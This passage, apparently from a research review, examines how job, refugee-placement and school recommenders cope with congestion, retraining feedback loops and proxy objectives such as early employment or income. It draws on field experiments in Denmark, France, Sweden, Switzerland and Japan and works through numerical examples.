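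The changes in behaviour also look too small to explain the 76 extra hours of work. Recommendations raised the share of applications going to recommended occupations by 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%. For someone who sends two applications a week, roughly the minimum required, this redirects one application every year and a half. Job seekers may have sent further applications that they didn't register, or the advice may have led them to better vacancies within the same occupations. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the benefit shrinks with scale than it does for any particular mechanism.

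### Giving advice to the people it helps most

If advice works best when few people get it, an employment service has to choose who gets it. In Danish regions where a low share of job seekers got advice, recommendations raised hours worked about four times as much for people looking in occupations with few vacancies per job seeker as for people looking in occupations with many. Vacancy information seemed to help more in occupations with many vacancies, though that difference could be chance. *When to Broaden, When to Focus* (Klaeui, 2026) similarly finds that people who lose their jobs in markets with few vacancies gain from moving to other markets, while those who start in markets with many vacancies do better by concentrating on them.

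The long-term unemployed are another candidate. In the experiment in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026), a job search website suggested occupations and added them to people's searches. The suggestions had large positive effects on finding a stable job and on earning above a set total, especially for people who had been out of work longest. In the working-paper version, the effects were significant among people who used the website at least once.

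Targeting can keep the total amount of advice low, but it doesn't ensure that recipients are spread across different kinds of jobs. If an employment service advises only long-term unemployed waiters and gives them all the same three suggestions, advice may reach 5% of job seekers in the region but 80% of those applying for one kind of job. Altmann and colleagues therefore call for more research into which job seekers compete with one another.

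### A French experiment with limits on congestion

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) built the limit into the recommendations themselves. They worked with La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm"), a website of the French public employment service that uses administrative records to predict which firms will soon hire in a given occupation, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. The predictions accounted for 37% of the variation in firms' later hiring, measured on a logarithmic scale.

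The experiment involved about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. About 500,000 of the job seekers received emails with links to a few firms, and the rest received none. To choose the firms, the researchers built a model of each local labour market and looked for the recommendations that would lead to the most hires in total. The model took three things into account:

- Some firms hire far more people than others.
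- A person who changes occupation loses some of their value to an employer.
- Each further application to the same firm adds less to the number of people it hires.

The third of these stops the optimiser from sending everyone to the firm with the best prospects. Submodularity plays the same role in the refugee models.

The model's solution was a set of probabilities. Suppose a bakery chain could use 30 more applicants and 300 bakers live nearby. The model might give each baker a 10% chance of seeing the firm, and the software would then draw at random for each one. Two bakers with identical records could therefore get different recommendations, whereas a ranking by predicted chance would give them the same ones. The random draws also let the researchers compare people who saw a firm with similar people who didn't.

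The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. The extra hires came from firms on the website. Hiring by other firms didn't change, so the emails don't seem to have distracted people from better opportunities. Recommending a firm to someone made the firm 18% more likely to hire them.

According to a survey, job seekers applied to about 7% of the firms recommended to them, but they would have applied to about 6% even without the emails. If one in 143 of the additional applications led to a job, every 100,000 recommendations would produce about 1,000 more applications and seven more hires.

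The potential gain per application is larger. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the website. Much of this difference comes from choosing firms that were hiring. Even among firms that the website already considered promising, those with above-median predictions hired 3.4 times as many of their applicants as the others. Applicants were 1.5 times as likely to succeed in their own occupation as in a neighbouring one, so advice to look more widely helps only if better prospects elsewhere outweigh this disadvantage.

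The trial can't show how much the limit on congestion contributed to these results. The researchers randomly varied how many people they recommended each firm to, and success rates fell as firms received more applications. But so few people applied that the contrast between firms was weak and the estimate was imprecise. New York's school trial had the same problem.

As in the Swiss refugee trial, some of the extra jobs might otherwise have gone to people in the comparison group, here the 300,000 people who got no emails. If so, the 1% overstates the rise in total employment.

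### Sweden: randomising vacancies as well as people

An experiment that also varies which vacancies it recommends can provide more evidence on this. Behaghel and colleagues point to one in Sweden, by Lena Hensvik and co-authors, that made 59 million recommendations of specific advertised vacancies. Job seekers who saw them had 0.6% higher employment. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes the software as using collaborative filtering based on the advertisements people had clicked on.

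The experiment randomised job seekers to test whether recommendations help those who get them, and vacancies to test whether employers benefit too. If recommended vacancies were no more likely to be filled than others, the job seekers who gained would probably have taken jobs that someone else would have had. The Swedish researchers found only limited congestion.

The Swedish result is encouraging, but a gain of 0.6% means only six more people in work for every 1,000 who would have had jobs anyway. The Danish gains at low shares were more than ten times as large, so competition could reduce them by much more. The Swedish recommendations were also for individual vacancies chosen from each person's clicks, which probably spread people more widely than a fixed list of five occupations.

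### Spreading vacancies with optimal transport

Bied and colleagues rank vacancies for each worker by expected benefit, which combines how much the worker would like the job with the chance of getting it. If the software ranks vacancies separately for each worker, it can put the same vacancy first for many of them, however good the rankings are. One remedy is optimal transport, a branch of mathematics for finding the cheapest way to move goods from several sources to several destinations.

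For jobs, the goods are recommendations. Each job seeker has an equal amount to receive, and each vacancy has an equal amount to give out. Let $f_{ui}$ be the amount of vacancy $i$ that goes to person $u$, and $d_{ui}$ a cost that is low when the two are a good match. With $m$ people and $n$ vacancies, the software solves

$$\min_f \sum_{u,i} f_{ui}\,d_{ui} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i f_{ui} = \frac{1}{m}, \qquad \sum_u f_{ui} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad f_{ui} \ge 0.$$

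A separate ranking for each person has nothing like the second condition, which stops one vacancy from taking up most of the recommendations.

Suppose two cooks, Sara and Omar, are looking for work, and a hotel and a canteen each need one cook. The table gives made-up probabilities that each employer would find each cook suitable.

| | Hotel | Canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Sara | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Omar | 0.7 | 0.2 |

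Ranking jobs separately for each person puts the hotel first for both Sara and Omar. If both apply only there, the chance that the hotel finds at least one of them suitable is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.94$, which is also the expected number of jobs filled. Optimal transport recommends the canteen to Sara and the hotel to Omar, which raises the expected number to 1.3. The average score of the recommended jobs, the usual measure of relevance, falls from 0.75 to 0.65, even though the recommendations are more useful to the two of them together.

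ReCon, the method that Mashayekhi and colleagues developed, uses the cost

$$d_{ui} = \ln\frac{1 - p_{ui}}{p_{ui}},$$

where $p_{ui}$ is the score. Sending Sara to the hotel and Omar to the canteen costs −1.39 + 1.39 = 0. The other arrangement costs −0.41 − 0.85 = −1.25 (rounded), so it is the better one.

A strict solution would show each cook only one job. To make the problem easier to solve, ReCon adds a term $\varepsilon f_{ui}\ln f_{ui}$ for each pair to the quantity it minimizes. This term also favors spreading each cook's share across several jobs. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, all of Omar's share goes to the hotel. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the hotel gets 65% of it. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the hotel gets only 52%, so the scores hardly matter.

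Earlier methods trained an ordinary recommender first and then rearranged its lists. ReCon includes the transport problem in the training. If $O_M$ is the recommender's usual error and $O_C$ the cost from the transport problem, it minimises

$$O_M + \lambda O_C.$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, this is the ordinary recommender. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to spreading job seekers across vacancies. Because the scores account for congestion, the operator can keep updating the model as applications come in without rearranging the lists in a separate step.

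Mashayekhi and colleagues tested ReCon on ten days of applications from the Flemish employment service and ten from CareerBuilder, a commercial job site. They trained it on the first six days, tuned it on the seventh and checked whether its lists contained the jobs that people applied to in the last three. With well-chosen values of $\lambda$, ReCon spread recommendations more evenly than the ordinary recommender, and by this measure they were about as relevant, sometimes slightly more so. Other settings reduced relevance more, and ReCon took longer to train.

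The test was easier than real use would be. The researchers kept only people and jobs with at least four applications in the data, which left out the neglected vacancies that a method for spreading applicants should help most. They measured how evenly the lists showed jobs, but not how many people found one. A list scored well on relevance if it predicted the applications that people had made without seeing it. By that standard, advice that led Sara to apply to the canteen would count as a mistake if she had previously applied to the hotel.

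### Recommending the jobs that are hard to fill

ReCon gives every vacancy the same weight, but some employers need twenty people and others need none until next month. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, by Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), shows why this matters on Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts. Timee recommends job templates, such as evening work at a particular restaurant. Workers save the templates they like and get a notification when the employer posts a shift.

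A recommender designed to maximise the number of templates workers save will favour the popular ones. Workers then fill their lists with templates, many of which rarely have shifts, while other employers can't find enough people. Sekiya and colleagues therefore limited how often the software could show each template. Their adaptive limits depend on how many shifts an employer has recently posted and how many went unfilled.

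They first compared several designs in a simulation based on Timee's data, measuring the share of active job seekers who found a shift for a given day.

| Recommender | Found a shift |
|---|---|
| Most likely to be saved | 57.6% |
| Fixed limits for each template | 64.2% |
| Adaptive limits | 69.5% |
| Adaptive limits, version for a large platform | 70.0% |

Fixed limits achieved about half of the improvement. The rest came from directing workers to employers with unfilled shifts.

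Timee then made the last version the default in Aomori prefecture for a month from 12 January 2026 and kept the old recommender in neighbouring Iwate. Matches rose in Aomori relative to Iwate, and fewer templates went almost unseen. The share of posted shifts that workers filled didn't clearly change. Sekiya and colleagues expect a change in that share to take longer, because workers build up their lists of saved jobs gradually.

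Workers also became more likely to save a job they were shown, because the new recommender showed them more variety. The old one had kept showing people the same popular templates. The number of open shifts didn't explain the increase.

The comparison has only one prefecture on each side, so anything else that changed in Aomori that month, such as a large employer needing extra staff, would look like an effect of the software. The researchers compared each prefecture with its own earlier results, which removes lasting differences between the two prefectures but not the effect of another change that happened at the same time.

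## Retraining on data that the recommender has shaped

A recommender helps decide who goes where, and their results become the records from which its next version learns. Perdomo and colleagues studied the simplest form of this loop, repeated retraining. The operator deploys a model, waits for the data it produces, fits the best model to those data alone and deploys that one. If $\theta_t$ is the model in round $t$, the next model is

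$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)).$$

The procedure stops if it reaches a performatively stable model, because refitting then returns the same model.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining works well for the biased coin. The forecaster announces 70%, sees 74% heads, announces 74%, then sees 74.8%. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap to the stable forecast of 75%, because an extra percentage point in the announcement raises the share of heads by only a fifth of a point.

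Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

The three constants have the following meanings:

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the world to the model. It limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two data distributions is the least average distance by which one would have to shift the points of one to turn it into the other.
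- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss function. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter changes by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. If it is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best fit, so a small change in the data can't move the best fit far.

Two models that differ by one unit produce data at most $\varepsilon$ apart. This difference in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, which moves the loss's lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

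If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a forecast. Suppose a school tutors every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%, and that tutored students always graduate while the others never do. No forecast is stable in this case. If the model forecasts 0% for a group of students, they are tutored and graduate, so the retrained model forecasts 100% for similar students. Those students get no tutoring and don't graduate, so the next forecast is 0% again.

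In the two towns, A's lead in job chances is $0.30 - 0.005x$ when $x$ of the 100 newcomers go there. Suppose the analyst publishes last year's lead, and the next number to go to A is

$$50 + s(0.30 - 0.005x),$$

kept between 0 and 100. Here $s$ measures how strongly people respond. With $s = 100$, each percentage point of lead brings one more person to A, and with $s = 300$ it brings three.

| $s$ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | People in work in the long run |
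|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 58 | 51 | 47 |
| 200 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 46 and 35.5 in turn |
| 300 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 and 40 in turn |

With $s = 100$, the number in A settles near 53. With $s = 300$, it swings between 100 and 0, and an average of 35 people find work, 11 fewer than before anybody published a forecast. If we use squared error to measure how well the model predicts A's lead, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal and $\varepsilon$ is $0.005s$, so the theorem guarantees convergence when $s$ is below 200.

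At exactly 200, a correct forecast exists and brings 55 people to A, but an analyst who starts from 20 and retrains every year never finds it. An agency that can search only by retraining may therefore miss a correct forecast even when one exists.

Smaller corrections to the forecast can help. If the analyst publishes the average of the old forecast and the newly measured lead, the number in A settles at 56 even with $s = 300$. Delays in recording outcomes make the problem worse. If outcomes take three years to arrive, three cohorts of 100 go to A before the forecast changes, and then three go to B.

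The theorem offers no guarantee for a tool like GeoMatch. GeoMatch uses decision trees, which don't have the smoothly curved loss that the proof needs, and its optimiser can swap two people's cantons after a tiny change in a prediction. The version of the theorem for limited data also requires many records. With seven personal characteristics and one outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of records by $2^8$, or 256. Switzerland's quotas give it more protection, because they keep the number of refugees in each canton stable regardless of what the models predict.

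### The town nobody tries again

The row for $s = 300$ assumes that the analyst learns A's lead every year. But when all 100 newcomers go to A, nobody looks for work in B, so the placement records can't show that the chance of finding work there has risen to 0.50.

Suppose the analyst has only those records and everyone goes to the town with the higher forecast. As before, 20 people go to A in the first year, and all 100 go there in the second because its forecast is higher, but only 30% find work. B has no new records, so its forecast stays at 0.42, which is now higher than A's. In the third year, everyone goes to B, where 40% find work. That is still higher than A's latest figure of 0.30, so everyone goes to B every year after that.

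Nobody tries A again, although the first person sent there would have a 0.70 chance of a job. The model is performatively stable, and 40 people find work each year instead of the original 46. Keeping all the old records doesn't help, because A still looks worse than B. The 100 people from A's crowded year outweigh the 20 from its good year, so A's average over the first two years is 35%, while B's average never falls below 40%.

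A recommender can also stop sending people to a destination because of bad luck alone. If five people go to a small town where each has a 50% chance of finding work, there is nearly a one in five chance that at most one of them finds it. The town's recorded rate is then 20% or less, and a recommender that relies on this figure sends nobody else. If four of the five had found work, the recommender would have sent more people, and their results would soon have corrected the estimate. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, because the recommender stops collecting the data that would correct them.

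Quotas ensure that every canton receives people, but a canton can still stop receiving particular kinds of people. If the algorithm never sends older couples to Geneva, it gets no new data on how they fare there. Records from the smallest cantons are scarce even without this problem. Appenzell Innerrhoden would receive about four of the trial's 2,000 cases.

### Random placements, arrival counts and records of advice

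Placing some people at random supplies the missing data, but it can leave fewer people in work if the model ignores crowding. Suppose the agency in the two towns sends five randomly chosen people to each town and lets the other 90 follow the forecast. The five in A now have a 0.68 chance of work, so the analyst learns that A is better than its forecast. The next year, the other 90 all go to A and its rate falls to 0.32, so the year after that they go back to B. The number in A swings between 5 and 95, and on average 37 people find work, fewer than the 40 who did when nobody went to A.

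The analyst also needs to model the number of arrivals, and the records from the first three years are enough to do this. A's rate was 0.62 with 20 arrivals and 0.30 with 100, a fall of 0.4 percentage points per person. B's was 0.42 with 80 arrivals and 0.40 with 100, a fall of 0.1 points per person. An authority that assigns people can use these two lines to calculate the best split, which is 40 in A and 60 in B. The caps that Chiang and colleagues set for New York's schools also rest on a model of arrivals.

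Real records would be much harder to interpret. With only 20 people in A, chance alone would typically move the employment rate by about 11 points. A's rate might also have fallen because a factory closed in the second year, in which case the agency should send fewer people there until the town recovers. But if crowding caused the fall, A is a good destination again as soon as fewer people are sent there. Deliberately varying how many people are sent to each of many similar towns would help to separate the two causes.

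Kasy and Teytelboym (2023), in *Matching with semi-bandits*, propose a way to experiment less wastefully than by placing a fixed share of people at random. They consider an authority that repeatedly matches people to limited places without knowing in advance how well each match will turn out, as in refugee resettlement or foster care. Their method adapts Thompson sampling. The software keeps a range of plausible values for each match, draws one value at random from each range and chooses the best matching as if the draws were true. It therefore occasionally tries matches with uncertain results, and tries them less often once the data show that they are poor. Kasy and Teytelboym prove an upper bound on the expected regret, the total loss from not having known the best matches at the start.

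Because places get crowded, an agency learns more from such draws if it makes one for each person rather than one for the whole cohort. After the third year in the two towns, the latest records show 30 of 100 people in work in A and 40 of 100 in B. Given the uncertainty in these figures, a random draw would put A ahead about 7% of the time. If the software makes one draw for the whole cohort, it will occasionally send all 100 people to A, and the result will be another bad year. If it makes a separate draw for each person, about seven people go to A and have a 0.67 chance of work. Their results show how good A is when it isn't crowded, which the agency can't learn by sending all 100 people there.

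Experiments give some people worse placements than the software could have found. The random placements in the Swiss trial also gave the researchers data that the algorithm hadn't shaped. An authority that wanted such data permanently could place a tenth of cases at random, giving up roughly a tenth of the average gain.

Operators need to record what they advised as well as where people went. Suppose a voluntary tool recommends B to everyone, but ten people go to A because they already have jobs there. If the records omit the advice, A appears to have a 100% employment rate, and the next model will recommend it to people who have no job waiting there. A log of the advice would show that all ten had ignored it. The log would also give the adoption rate, which the analyst needs to predict how many people the next recommendation will move.

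The Swiss system logged the canton GeoMatch recommended to the officer and the canton where each case went, so Bansak and colleagues could compare the two. Officers' comments showed that many of the rare overrides involved family ties or medical needs. The researchers could also determine which canton GeoMatch would have recommended for each case in the comparison group, and about 8.5% of those cases had gone there anyway.

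### Shifts that the recommender did not cause

A deployed model can get worse for reasons other than its own influence. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performative effects from concept drift, the wider term for any change over time in the data a model has to predict. Retraining handles all such changes the same way, even though changing the model will affect crowding but not a recession.

The Swiss trial is an example of an outside shift. Its weak results for people placed in 2020 and 2021 are consistent with disruption from COVID-19. Restrictions covered 81% of the first two years after placement for the 2020 group, 28% for the 2021 group and less than 1% for later groups. The restrictions affected restaurants and hotels, where many refugees find their first jobs. In the early period, the models' rankings also didn't predict which of a person's highly ranked cantons would turn out better.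 In 2022 and 2023, higher-ranked cantons led to more work.

GeoMatch can't plausibly have caused this. The authority was free to choose any canton for about a third of adult placements under the fast-track procedure, and the algorithm chose the canton for at most half of those. The predictions also improved as GeoMatch placed more people, when they should have become worse if its own influence had been making them less accurate.

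Quarterly retraining did little to help the models adapt to the pandemic, because the first people placed, in January 2020, had complete three-year outcomes only in early 2023, a few months before the trial ended. For nearly all of the trial's three and a half years, the training data contained no complete outcomes from GeoMatch's own placements, so the trial could hardly have revealed a retraining loop.

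Using outcomes that can be measured sooner can shorten the wait for new training data. In *Random Distribution Shift in Refugee Placement* (2023), Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler compare three ways to train a placement model when conditions keep changing. The standard method predicts the long-term outcome directly, so it must rely on data from earlier arrivals. The proxy method uses data from more recent arrivals and an outcome that is available sooner. The hybrid method combines the two. For example, it might use older records to learn how early work relates to later work, and newer records to learn which refugees find early work in which places.

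The standard method fails when conditions have changed since the earlier arrivals came, and the proxy method fails when the early outcome poorly predicts the later one. The researchers show that the hybrid method works well in both situations. To their surprise, the proxy and hybrid methods both beat the standard one on data about asylum seekers in the Netherlands.

The Swiss trial of GeoMatch shows how much the choice of proxy matters. The tool's advantage appeared only after the first year, so anyone who had judged it by first-year employment would have concluded that it had no effect. A model trained on first-year employment might likewise have missed the differences between cantons that mattered most by the third year. Faster data also don't stop swings that the recommender itself causes. If people in the two towns respond too strongly, retraining more often only makes them change direction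 sooner.

School admissions results can change even when the schools, their rules and their seats stay the same. A model might learn from last year's records that students with certain grades got into a program, but if stronger students apply this year, the same grades may not be enough. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, study how much one new applicant can change the results of others. At a full school with one ranked list, a newcomer who ranks above the last student admitted takes that student's place. At a school that admits half its students by English scores and half by maths scores, who loses a place depends on the newcomer's strengths. A music department that wants as many cellists as violinists might admit a new cellist along with a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and drop two bassists to make room.

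Dong and colleagues prove that a model which evaluates each applicant separately against a fixed cutoff can't fully represent any school with limited seats. Ranking all the applicants by score and admitting the top ones solves this only if the school itself uses a single ranked list.

They then tested 199 New York high school programs, using about 107,000 applications from the 2021 round and 104,500 from 2022. To rule out changes in admission policy, they generated all the results with a simulator that applied the same rules in both years. They trained models on the 2021 applicants and gradually replaced those applicants with the 2022 ones. Accuracy fell, even on the 2021 students whose results the models had been trained on, because those students now had different rivals. It hardly fell at programs with a single list, but fell more at programs that reserve seats for several groups and so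 use up to six lists.

The applicants in this test changed because of ordinary year-to-year variation, not because of a recommender. But advice that sends stronger students to a program would also change its applicants, and a model trained on last year's admissions would miss the effect in the same way. New York's own labels avoid part of the problem because the city simulates the schools' rules instead of learning them from past results, but the simulation still starts from last year's lists.

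### Whether anyone has measured the loop

No published field study appears to have measured how retraining a recommender on data it has shaped affects refugee placement, school admissions or job search. Bied and colleagues, for example, deliberately leave competition between job seekers out of the model behind their job recommender. The evidence comes from simulations of other kinds of choice. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated periodic retraining with data from online shopping and music streaming. As more people followed the recommendations, individuals' choices could become more varied while overall demand often became more concentrated on popular items. This is weak evidence about towns or schools because, unlike songs, they have a limited number of places.

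Restaurants are a closer comparison. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates three years of restaurant recommendations in Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco. The simulation uses the recorded movements of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area, limits how far people travel and gives every venue a weekly capacity. Each week, the software retrains on the previous four months of visits, including those that followed its own recommendations. A venue without recent visits drops out of the recommendations, as town A did.

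Under each of the four main algorithms and in every city, at least a fifth of the venues stopped receiving visits from the simulated residents. Weng and colleagues also ran each algorithm after training it only once, on the original visits, and found that retraining caused more than half of the loss. Venues in poorer and less busy neighbourhoods were the most likely to lose all their visits. Moving less popular venues up the rankings more than halved the loss, but made the algorithms modestly worse at predicting past visits.

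These figures don't transfer to refugees or schools. Restaurant software can retrain on thousands of visits a week, while a placement agency may wait years for a few hundred outcomes, and a town with a quota can't lose all its arrivals. But comparing software that retrains with software that doesn't is the right test, and an employment service with many local markets could run it with real job seekers.

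New York may already have a loop of this kind, because the city now calculates its labels from applications that earlier labels may have influenced. A High label may attract applicants, which would raise the cutoff and turn the label into a Medium the next year, and the Medium would drive applicants away. But nobody has shown that this explains why some High labels became unreliable.

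## Employment, income and test scores as stand-ins for wellbeing

Retraining can improve a recommender's forecasts of employment, but it can't show whether employment was the right thing to forecast. People also care about what flat they can afford, how safe the streets are and whether they live near relatives. No government register combines all this into one measure, so designers choose a proxy objective, a measurable outcome that the software optimises in place of what people care about.

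### What each system optimises

| System | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| American refugee matching | Whether a refugee has a job | 90 days after arrival |
| GeoMatch in Switzerland | Share of months in work | First three years |
| Canadian decision helper | Income from employment | First full calendar year after arrival |
| New York school recommendations | A school's graduation rate, college readiness and safety | Results of earlier students |
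| Job platforms | Clicks, saved jobs, applications or hires | Seconds to months after a recommendation |

Designers mostly choose figures that somebody already collects. In *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, Bansak and Paulson (2020) explain that employment after 90 days is the only outcome that American resettlement agencies have to report, which made it the natural one to optimise. The Swiss measure comes from employment histories linked to the migration authority's register, and the Canadian one from tax returns.

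Job platforms have more outcomes to choose from. Bied and colleagues list what various job recommenders learn to predict: clicks for the one that researchers tested at the Swedish employment service, clicks and applications at Indeed, and applications and saved jobs at LinkedIn. Economists' experiments in Denmark, France and the Netherlands aimed at hires. A hire matters more to a job seeker than a click, but it is much rarer. The French data that Bied and colleagues used cover over 1.1 million search sessions but only 75,744 hires.

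### A higher income and a worse life

Suppose Hanna, who has a small child, can settle in Easton or Westbrook. Her sister lives in Westbrook and would look after the child while Hanna works. The table gives invented amounts for one year.

| | Easton | Westbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Income after tax | $52,000 | $46,000 |
| Rent | $21,600 | $14,400 |
| Left after rent | $30,400 | $31,600 |
| Childcare | $6,000 | $0 |
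| Visits to her sister | $1,200 | $0 |
| Left in the end | $23,200 | $31,600 |

A tool that ranks towns by income recommends Easton, where Hanna would have $8,400 less a year to live on and would rarely see her sister.

Of the things income leaves out, rent is the easiest to account for. Ferwerda and colleagues repeated their Canadian simulation after subtracting the yearly rent of a two-bedroom flat in each region, and the predicted gains were similar, so high rents don't explain them away. But tax returns don't record who looks after a child or whether a job is dangerous. The American measure counts a night shift in a meat-packing plant the same as a job in a refugee's own profession.

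The timing of the measurement also matters. On day 90, an engineer counts as a success if she started washing dishes in her second month, but as a failure if she is spending her first year learning English and getting her qualifications recognised, even if she is working as an engineer by the third year.

Finally, the measure may reflect somebody else's interests. If Hanna moves to Easton, the government collects more tax, while she pays for the rent and childcare. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) treats predicted employment as the government's measure of welfare, which may differ from what refugee families want. Similarly, a job site that counts clicks measures what gets people's attention, which may be a job they have no chance of getting.

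### Why optimising can widen the gap

Suppose we could put a money value on everything that income leaves out. A person's wellbeing in a town is then $W = Y + V$, where $Y$ is income and $V$ is the value of the rest. Among the towns open to her, suppose that $V$ falls by $b$ dollars on average for each extra dollar of income. If a recommender moves her to a town where her income is higher by $\Delta Y$, her wellbeing changes on average by

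$$\Delta W = (1-b)\,\Delta Y.$$

A $10,000 gain in income is worth $4,000 to her if $b = 0.6$ and leaves her $2,000 worse off if $b = 1.2$. Moving from Westbrook to Easton adds $6,000 to Hanna's income but brings other losses equivalent to $14,400, so her $b$ is $14,400 / 6,000 = 2.4$.

$b$ is likely to be above zero, because employers in expensive or remote places often have to pay more to attract staff, and unpleasant jobs may pay extra for the same reason. Software that searches for the highest income will tend to find these places. If $b$ is above zero, the gain it reports exceeds the gain in wellbeing by $b\,\Delta Y$, which grows as the software finds towns with higher incomes.

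A wider choice of regions makes the reported gain larger but less reliable. In the Canadian simulation, the average gain for people who followed the advice roughly doubled when the number of acceptable regions rose from 10 to 25. Earlier immigrants with similar backgrounds had been less likely to choose the 15 added regions, perhaps because those regions had drawbacks that don't show up in income.

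This differs from the winner's curse that Bastani and colleagues studied, because better data can correct an overestimate of income. The advice would still be bad for Hanna even if the forecast for Easton were exactly right.

### Early jobs and later lives

Early employment predicts later employment poorly in at least some settings. In the Swiss trial, GeoMatch's benefit appeared only after the first year. In *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration*, Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues describe a German case in which an early advantage faded. Battisti, Peri and Romiti found in 2022 that immigrants with many compatriots nearby got jobs sooner but invested less in their skills, which later reduced their advantage. A tool that optimised employment at 90 days would favour places where immigrants have many compatriots.

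A poor choice of region can last a long time. Ferwerda and colleagues cite research finding that more than 80% of recent economic immigrants to Canada were still in their arrival city ten years after arriving. They have no evidence that choosing a region by first-year income harms later earnings, but they consider it possible and recommend monitoring it.

School results can be just as hard to interpret. The Chilean report cards raised children's test scores and entrance exam results but didn't make them more likely to finish school.

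There is even less evidence on whether better placements make migrants more satisfied with their lives. The published analyses of the Swiss trial examine employment and moves between cantons, not satisfaction. Ferwerda and colleagues list satisfaction among the outcomes that a future Canadian trial could measure. Research on matching also tends to define harm by employment. Lee and colleagues, for example, would count a placement that separated relatives as harmless if it did not reduce the number of refugees who found work.

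The closest substitute is evidence on refugees' social lives, which Kappenberger and colleagues describe as closely associated with wellbeing. In German survey data, having a job or training place had a correlation of 0.23 with having frequent contact with people from outside one's own region of the world, so employment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in this contact.

### Optimising jobs or social contact in Germany

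Kappenberger and colleagues used these data to test how one outcome changes when a government optimises the other. They trained two models on 11,228 survey responses from 6,312 refugees, one to predict work or training and one to predict social contact. They then simulated arrivals from 2016 to 2021 and placed them in Germany's 16 federal states in three ways. The first followed the country's current procedure, which is almost random within each state's quota. The other two kept close to the same quotas, but one maximised predicted employment and the other maximised predicted contact. The table gives the average changes over 100 runs, relative to the current procedure.

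| Software maximises | Work or training | Social contact |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +4.6% | +1.2% |
| Social contact | −0.2% (not significant) | +4.8% |

Optimising employment didn't damage social contact, but it produced only about a quarter of the social gain that was available. The gains in Strasser Ceballos and Kern's backtest were much larger, but the proportion was almost the same. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two studies share authors and both rely on German survey data.

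The simulation also updated the size of each community as people arrived. This lowered the predicted job prospects of refugees from Western Asia, the largest group, and raised their predicted social contact, because in the survey data a larger community was associated with less employment and more contact. The same performative effect can therefore make a placement look worse by one measure and better by another.

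The gain in employment also varied widely around the average. The software sent people with good prospects to states where it predicted they would do best, which raised employment by up to 60% in some states. People with poorer prospects more often went to states with high unemployment. The gap between men and women widened too. Inequality by religion, schooling and region of origin didn't clearly change.

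These results depend heavily on two weak models. Only 43% of the people the employment model predicted would be in work or training actually were. The simulation also used the same models to choose placements and to simulate their outcomes, so it couldn't detect a placement that looked good only because a model was wrong. The significance tests show that the results hold across repeated simulations, but they don't show that real refugees would benefit.

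Kappenberger and colleagues optimised one outcome at a time, so their results don't show how much of each outcome a compromise would give up. Bansak and Paulson measured one compromise by simulating the placement of 1,175 American refugee cases from 2016. Maximising employment overloaded some local offices while others had nothing to do. A version that also spread arrivals over time cut waiting by 88% and lowered predicted employment by only 2%. Balancing office workloads is easier than accommodating family ties, but the example shows that many placements can score nearly as well as the best one.

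### A job people like and a job they can get

Job recommenders can learn something about people's wellbeing from the jobs they apply for. Bied and colleagues built a model of job search to work out how.

In the model, a job seeker looks at vacancies one by one. For each vacancy, $U$ is the value of the job to her and $p$ is her chance of being hired if she applies. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so a job with a low $p$ has to be more attractive to be worth an application. Let $U^*(p)$ be the lowest value at which she would apply, and let $\varepsilon$ be a personal taste that the software can't see. She applies if

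$$U + \varepsilon > U^*(p).$$

The benefit of showing her a vacancy depends on how far the job exceeds this threshold and on her chance of getting it. Under the model's assumption about how tastes vary, the best ranking is by the index

$$\Gamma = p \times \left[-\ln(1 - p_a)\right],$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that she applies. An operator can therefore calculate the index from predicted applications and hires, without asking her to put a value on each job. The table shows an invented example.

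| Vacancy | Chance she applies | Chance of being hired if she applies | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum guide | 60% | 2% | 0.018 |
| Hotel receptionist | 30% | 10% | 0.036 |
| Warehouse worker | 2% | 30% | 0.006 |

Ranking by applications puts the museum first, and ranking by the chance of being hired puts the warehouse first. The index puts the hotel first, a job she would quite like and has a reasonable chance of getting. Predicting completed hires means ranking by $p \times p_a$, which also puts the hotel first here. But this ranking undervalues jobs that people want very much, because an application shows only that someone thought a job was worth applying for, not how much they wanted it.

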